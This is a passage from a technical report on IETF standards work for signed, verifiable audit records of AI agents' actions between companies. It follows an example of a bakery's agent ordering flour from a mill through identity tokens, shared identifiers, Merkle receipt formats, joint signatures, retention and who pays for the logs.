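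The draft has identifiers for five existing log formats, from Claude, Gemini, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor. Translating directly between every pair would take 20 one-way translators, whereas translating each into a common format takes five. But Birkholz and colleagues give no field-by-field rules for those translations. They note that the recording tool's version affects how it converts the original data, so two translators may produce different records from the same log. They also designed the format mainly around coding agents, with fields for code repositories and edited lines. The part that attributes lines of code to an agent had not been tested on real sessions when they published the draft in February 2026. That version expired on 29 August.

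Translating a log after the mill signs it also breaks the signature, which covers only the original bytes. The mill should keep the signed original and give the auditor the translation as a reading aid. The draft lets companies sign a log in its original format, but puts the format's name in the unprotected header, which the signature doesn't cover. The name should also be in the signed part.

### Identical bytes

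To refer to each other's records by hash, the two companies must compute the hash from the same bytes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) is commonly used for this. It fixes the field order, spacing and number format.

At a hackathon before the July meeting, seven parties tested agent records against each other's software. Steven Mih, whose Agent Action Capsule was the main format in the tests, reported that JCS alone was not enough to produce matching hashes. Some programs removed empty fields before applying it and others kept them, so the same order with an empty "note" field could have two hashes. After the participants wrote down a rule for empty fields, four separately written programs produced identical bytes.

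Another team found that a log entry must contain the hash of an identifier's 32 raw bytes, not of its 64-character text form. Both hashes look right on a screen, but they lead to different positions in a Merkle tree or to none.

Mih wants the working group to standardise these rules without specifying what a record means. Each record's identifier would be

*id* = SHA-256(JCS(record without its *id* field)),

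and verifiers would have to recompute it instead of trusting the one they receive. The *id* field has to be left out because a record can't contain its own hash.

These rules would be useful when two programs build the same record separately, or rebuild one from a database. For the flour order, it is easier for the mill to keep the signed order exactly as it arrived. The signature covers those bytes, so nobody has to recreate them. Establishing that 200 sacks and 5,000 kg are the same quantity takes an agreed format for orders, which neither method provides. Industries already have such formats for electronic invoices and purchase orders.

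### Who the agent is, and what it may do

The IETF has made more progress on agent identity than on agent records. In July 2026, Kasselman (2026) and co-authors from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta revised a draft on how agents prove who they are and obtain permission. A working group has since adopted the draft under the name AIMS (AI Identity Management System), according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page.

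AIMS uses OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. For the flour order, it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner signs in to the bakery's authorization server, which issues permissions, and approves the agent's access.
2. The server gives the agent a token that identifies both the agent and the owner.
3. The agent exchanges this token for a grant that the mill's authorization server will accept.
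4. The mill's server issues its own token, and the agent presents it with the order.

The mill then has evidence of which agent placed the order and on whose behalf. But the token may allow orders of any size, so it doesn't show that the owner approved 200 sacks. Under Kasselman's draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't enough, and an authorization server must issue a grant. The server can ask the owner through a notification on their phone. Kasselman acknowledges that the suggested protocol for this doesn't fit well when the agent needs approval mid-task.

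The draft also sets a minimum for audit logs. Both companies could record the flour order like this:

```
agent                 bakery-bookkeeper
acting for            the bakery's owner
resource              the mill's ordering system
action and decision   place order, allowed
time and identifier   2026-09-07 08:15 UTC, tx-7c1e
risk state            normal
revocations           none
```

These entries contain all seven required fields and match exactly, yet the companies disagree by 180 sacks. The required fields don't include the arguments that determine what an action does, such as the quantity, price or recipient. Zhao found the same omission in the working group's September version and suggests adding these arguments.

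The missing arguments may be in a token. AIMS describes transaction tokens, which can include an amount and are invalid if the transaction changes. But these tokens are meant for services inside one company, and Kasselman advises companies to log only a token's identifier or hash. If nobody keeps the token itself, the auditor can't recover the amount from the log.

### One identifier for both records

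The example above also assumes that both companies use the same identifier, "tx-7c1e". AIMS requires each log to include a transaction or request identifier, but doesn't specify how two companies would come to share one.

In May, Ericsson's Mirja Kühlewind, Microsoft's Pam Dingle and Henk Birkholz asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a new group for this problem (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). They pointed out that existing logs can't reliably connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation and the resulting action across companies. The proposed group would have defined a common record and a web header to carry audit information from one company to the next. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Later that month, the workload-identity group's agenda, listed with the IETF's meeting materials, included a proposal for a transaction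 identifier shared between companies.

An agreed number would help the auditor find the records, but the bakery could use the same number for two orders. The hash of the signed order is a better identifier if the order includes a random value, because the hash is then different for each order and changes if either company changes the quantity.

The companies must also decide where to put the identifier. If it is in the payload and the log holds only hashes, the service can't search for the other company's record. If it is in the header, the service can find both records, but so can anyone who can read the headers. The IETF minutes of November 2025 record a disagreement over whether headers should describe how statements relate to each other. Orie Steele warned that supporting such links in SCITT's web interface would take much longer. Birkholz suggested leaving the interface unchanged and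 adding separate search services later.

### Finding the other company's keys in 2031

The bakery can ask its own software firm for its keys, but in a dispute it also needs the mill's. Some statements at the hackathon identified their signers only by a short key identifier and a test name, so a verifier without the right key couldn't tell who had signed. Mih suggested either using a name that leads to a key file on the signer's website or including a chain of certificates in the statement. The certificates are safer for a dispute in 2031, and the bakery should archive them the same way as its own operator's.

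Authorization servers also have keys, and they publish the current ones at a web address. An auditor who checks a 2026 token in 2031 may find that the server removed the matching key years earlier.

Hardware evidence, such as a TRACE record, is even harder to check later. At the July meeting, Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute presented a case in which a logged record passed verification but the hardware evidence for the same session failed because it lacked a fresh random number from the verifier. An auditor can't send a new random number to the machine as it was in 2026. The mill therefore has to check the bakery's hardware evidence when it accepts the order, and keep the signed result.

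### Receipts that both companies can check

As of November 2025, neither of the two deployed services known to the SCITT group, Microsoft's and DataTrails', used the standard RFC 9162 tree.

Microsoft's service runs on its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a ledger that several servers maintain in protected hardware. Its leaf hash covers three items instead of one:

*L* = H(*t* ‖ H(*e*) ‖ *d*),

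where *t* is the hash of the complete ledger entry, *e* is evidence that the servers committed it, and *d* is the hash of the signed statement. Software written for RFC 9162 would compute H(0x00 ‖ statement) and never reach the signed root, even for an honest receipt.

DataTrails uses a Merkle mountain range, which keeps a row of full trees instead of one uneven tree. Seven entries form trees of four, two and one. Supporters of this format argue that several writers can add entries without coordinating and that operators can easily remove old data. They also point out that it needs no special hardware. By July 2026 the CCF format had reached the IETF's steering group. Supporters of the mountain-range format were still seeking its adoption, and how to change its algorithms was an open question.

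A verifier that supports all three trees must read the type from the receipt's protected header and reject types it doesn't know.

At the hackathon, participants registered the same signed statement with a CCF service and with an RFC 9162 log that Mih's project runs, and both receipts verified. The auditor in the flour dispute could likewise check a receipt from each company's preferred service, provided both services had accepted the same statement.

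Getting a statement accepted was the harder part. Mih's team first tried to register its own, but the CCF service's registration policy accepted only issuers with a particular kind of certificate-based name. The test that succeeded used a statement signed by Microsoft. In the flour order, a shared receipt format won't help if the mill's service rejects the bakery's signature, so the two services also need compatible rules about whose signatures they accept.

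Small differences in format can also break compatibility. Emirdag's profile for agent records uses header labels that differ from those in RFC 9943, so software that follows the RFC won't find those fields under the standard labels.

### One statement with two signatures

At the July meeting, Amaury Chamayou of Microsoft and Yogesh Deshpande of Arm proposed joint statements, in which several issuers sign the same payload. In their example, the component's maker, the device's maker and the deploying company all approve a piece of firmware. The transparency service would check every signature and apply its registration policy to each. The receipt would stay the same, and services that accept only single signatures would still comply with RFC 9943.

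A joint statement would suit the flour order well. The bakery's and the mill's systems would both sign a single record of "200 sacks, 4,800 euros" before the mill shipped anything, so there would be no separate versions to compare. If the bakery's gateway had sent an order for 20 sacks, it could refuse to sign for 200.

The drawback of a joint statement is that both companies must cooperate. If the mill doesn't sign, or the service rejects the mill's certificate, there is no joint statement. Each company should therefore register its own message first and use the joint statement as the final confirmation. Even a joint statement can't show how many sacks the mill delivered, so the bakery still needs a delivery note or a count at the door.

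### Retention periods and test cases

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months. AIMS leaves the period to each company. If the mill deletes its records after a year and the bakery complains after 18 months, the auditor will have only the bakery's record and can't infer anything about the order from the missing one. The contract should set one period for both companies, long enough to cover the later of their legal deadlines. It should also cover the signed messages, the keys and any salts.

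Developers also need shared test cases so they can find out, before a dispute arises, whether their programs agree. Mih's project published 32 test cases for signed statements, including faulty ones that a verifier must reject at a specified step. The faulty cases matter most, because a program that accepts everything would pass every test made from valid records. For orders between companies, the tests should include a changed quantity, a repeated order, a missing confirmation, an expired key and the same quantity expressed in two different units.

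The test files need protection too. Twice in 24 hours, participants in the hackathon found that material they had referred to had changed. In one case, somebody had regenerated a file under its old name, and in the other, somebody had overwritten part of a code repository's history. Both times, the participants noticed only because they hashed the material again.

These tests mostly showed that programs could compute the same hashes and verify each other's records. In one test, which came closer to the flour order, agents from two separate directories negotiated an agreement, and the resulting records identified both by hash. None tested whether an outside auditor could resolve a real disagreement between two companies.

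### Who will write the missing standards

The SCITT group may not continue long enough to do this work. In November 2025 its chairs described the existing documents as "in the home straight" (IETF 2025, slides), and by July that work was nearly finished, though the group was still receiving proposals for agent records, AI models and hardware. The chairs gave the group three options: finish the current work and close, adopt a new charter that covers some of the proposals, or set up a registry of formats so that other groups can use SCITT without expanding the SCITT group itself.

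A registry would be the least work, and it would stop two formats from using the same name. But the bakery's and the mill's records could both be in the registry and still have no common identifier. Sokolov proposed that SCITT standardise how records refer to each other and how services accept them, while another group would define delegation and permission for agents. That seems sensible, since the people who design Merkle proofs have no special knowledge of what agents should be allowed to do. But the IETF had just declined to host the obvious candidate for the second group.

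Mih argued that the rules for identical bytes fit the existing charter and that the group should adopt them immediately. One reason was that record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act would become enforceable nine days later, on 2 August, but a regulation dated 8 July had already postponed them to December 2027 and later. The group has time to choose carefully, though not much. The CCF receipt format, which doesn't deal with agents, took six and a half months to get from the call for adoption to the steering group.

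### Who runs the logs, and who pays

A standard can't supply a neutral company to run the log. Microsoft, DataTrails and Mih's company, Action State Group, each run a log to support their own formats. This is normal for a new technology, but the mill may hesitate to rely on a log owned by the bakery's supplier.

A single shared service would make the auditor's job much easier. Both companies' records would be in the same tree, under the same policy and with one kind of receipt. The auditor could see which company registered its record first and look in one place for orders that only one side had logged. The log would also have more readers, which makes equivocation harder. But the service's operator would learn from the headers who trades with whom across a whole industry, and could raise its prices once everyone depended on the service. A failure would also affect both sides of every dispute.

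With several services, the bakery doesn't have to trust the one that the mill pays, and a record can survive if one of them closes. Using several also requires more software and more keys to save. The auditor can't tell which of two entries in separate logs came first unless the services add reliable times to their receipts.

Several services with the same receipt format and compatible admission rules would be better. Each signed order and confirmation would go to two of them, one chosen by each company. This would double the fees, but storage is cheap, so most of the cost would be for staff, security and outside audits.

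The service could charge operators, since they submit the records, but if it depended on their fees it would have a reason to be lenient with them, as an auditor may be with the company that pays it. A trade association, an insurer or an online marketplace could pay instead and add the cost to its own charges. The mill and the bakery would then share the cost without either becoming the service's main customer.

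Whoever pays for a record should pay for its whole retention period when it is added. Under a yearly subscription, a software firm that went bankrupt in 2028 would stop paying for records that the bakery needs in 2031.
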